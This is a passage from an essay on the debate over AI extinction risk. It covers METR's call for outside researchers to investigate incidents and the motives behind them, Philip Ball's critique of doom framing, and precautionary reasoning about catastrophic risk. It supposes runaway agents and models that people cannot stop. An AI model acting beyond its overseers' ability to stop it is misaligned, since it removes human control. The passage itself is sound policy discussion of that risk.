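METR now wants independent researchers to be able to access training data and run the models involved in an incident, so that they can find out what motives lay behind it and how training produced them. If the researchers succeed, and can predict from the cause how the next model will behave, developers will be closer to NASA's engineers than to the crew of Titan. Repeated failure would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Either result would concern models that people can still stop, so it couldn't settle what would happen with a model they can't stop.

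### Does the framing need challenging?

Philip Ball, the science writer whose *Prospect* essay traced stories of rebellious machines back to *Frankenstein*, thinks arguing about probabilities already concedes too much, and that the real counter-argument is about how the AI industry has framed the debate. In his view, the industry has taught the public to be awed by its products, and people who predict doom help it by advertising how powerful AI is.

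Much of Ball's criticism is of media coverage, which has no bearing on the four premises. His complaint that the field confuses people with machines is also mostly irrelevant to them, because an AI doesn't need to be conscious to pursue a goal.

Ball comes closer with his criticism of AGI. He says companies define it by whichever human abilities they can measure and sell, and leave out the rest, such as empathy. If "more capable than humans" had no clear meaning, the first premise could be neither true nor false. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term AGI because people disagree so much about what it means, and write instead about a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. That description is still vague, but a system that could outdo people at science, strategy and hacking might be dangerous even if it lacked empathy. Ball also says that AI's real successes come from models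 that do one thing well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes. The Navier–Stokes result doesn't fit this claim well, because OpenAI attributes it to a language model.

His practical objection is that talk of extinction distracts governments from present harms. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, a specialist in science policy, who fears that regulators who plan for "a future fantasy" will "lose sight of where the real power lies". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, similarly want less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how people build AI into institutions. Some measures, such as a law requiring companies to report incidents and admit outside investigators, would help with fraud and privacy as well as with runaway agents. A worldwide ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would take years of diplomacy and do nothing for artists whose work companies had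 copied.

How much time governments should spend on each depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is, so the probabilities that Ball wanted to set aside still matter. *Big bang, low bar (2023)* defends the principle that the greater the possible damage, the less evidence people should need before they take a risk seriously. A government that accepted this principle could reject MIRI's figure of 90 per cent and still act on a chance of one in a hundred. It would need some evidence for that lower figure too, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe large enough to make a tiny probability seem urgent.
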